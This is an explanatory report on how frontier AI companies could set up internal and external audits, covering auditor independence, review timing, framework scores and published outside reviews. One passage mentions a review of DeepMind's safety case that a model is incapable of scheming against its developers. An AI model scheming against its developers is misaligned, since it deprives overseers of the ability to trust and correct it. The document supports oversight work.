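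Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them (such as security and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Findings about models are the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest and cost the most. Reviews of decision-making are cheap and last longer, but a company with excellent committees can still leave a known security hole open.

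Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. No part of an auditor's pay should be tied to developing or releasing models, and people who join from a safety team should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

Timing limits what such auditors can do. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days and estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to about half the time between releases. Auditors are therefore better placed to check how the company handled its last three close calls than to approve the next launch.

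Few AI developers seem to have set up internal audit of AI risk or appointed an executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Seven got zero for internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest with 50%. Eight got zero on whether they had an executive risk officer. Some companies may do more than they publish. The EU could add pressure to change. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage the most serious risks adequately, though they can choose whether to give that job to an internal auditor.

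Outside auditors have less reason to please the company's managers, but the company controls what they see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest relies heavily on what the company tells auditors, and is about the best that evaluators achieve today. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. The paper recommends giving auditors access to governance records and staff interviews, and restricting quick moves between auditing and the industry. It also calls for new ways to pay auditors, because those who depend on fees from a few large clients have reason to please them.

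The outside reviews so far have been useful despite the limits on them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming against its developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it, though the company removed nothing.

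For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw far more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. An internal auditor could show the board that evidence without publishing it, along with the first draft of each test report and the version executives eventually read.
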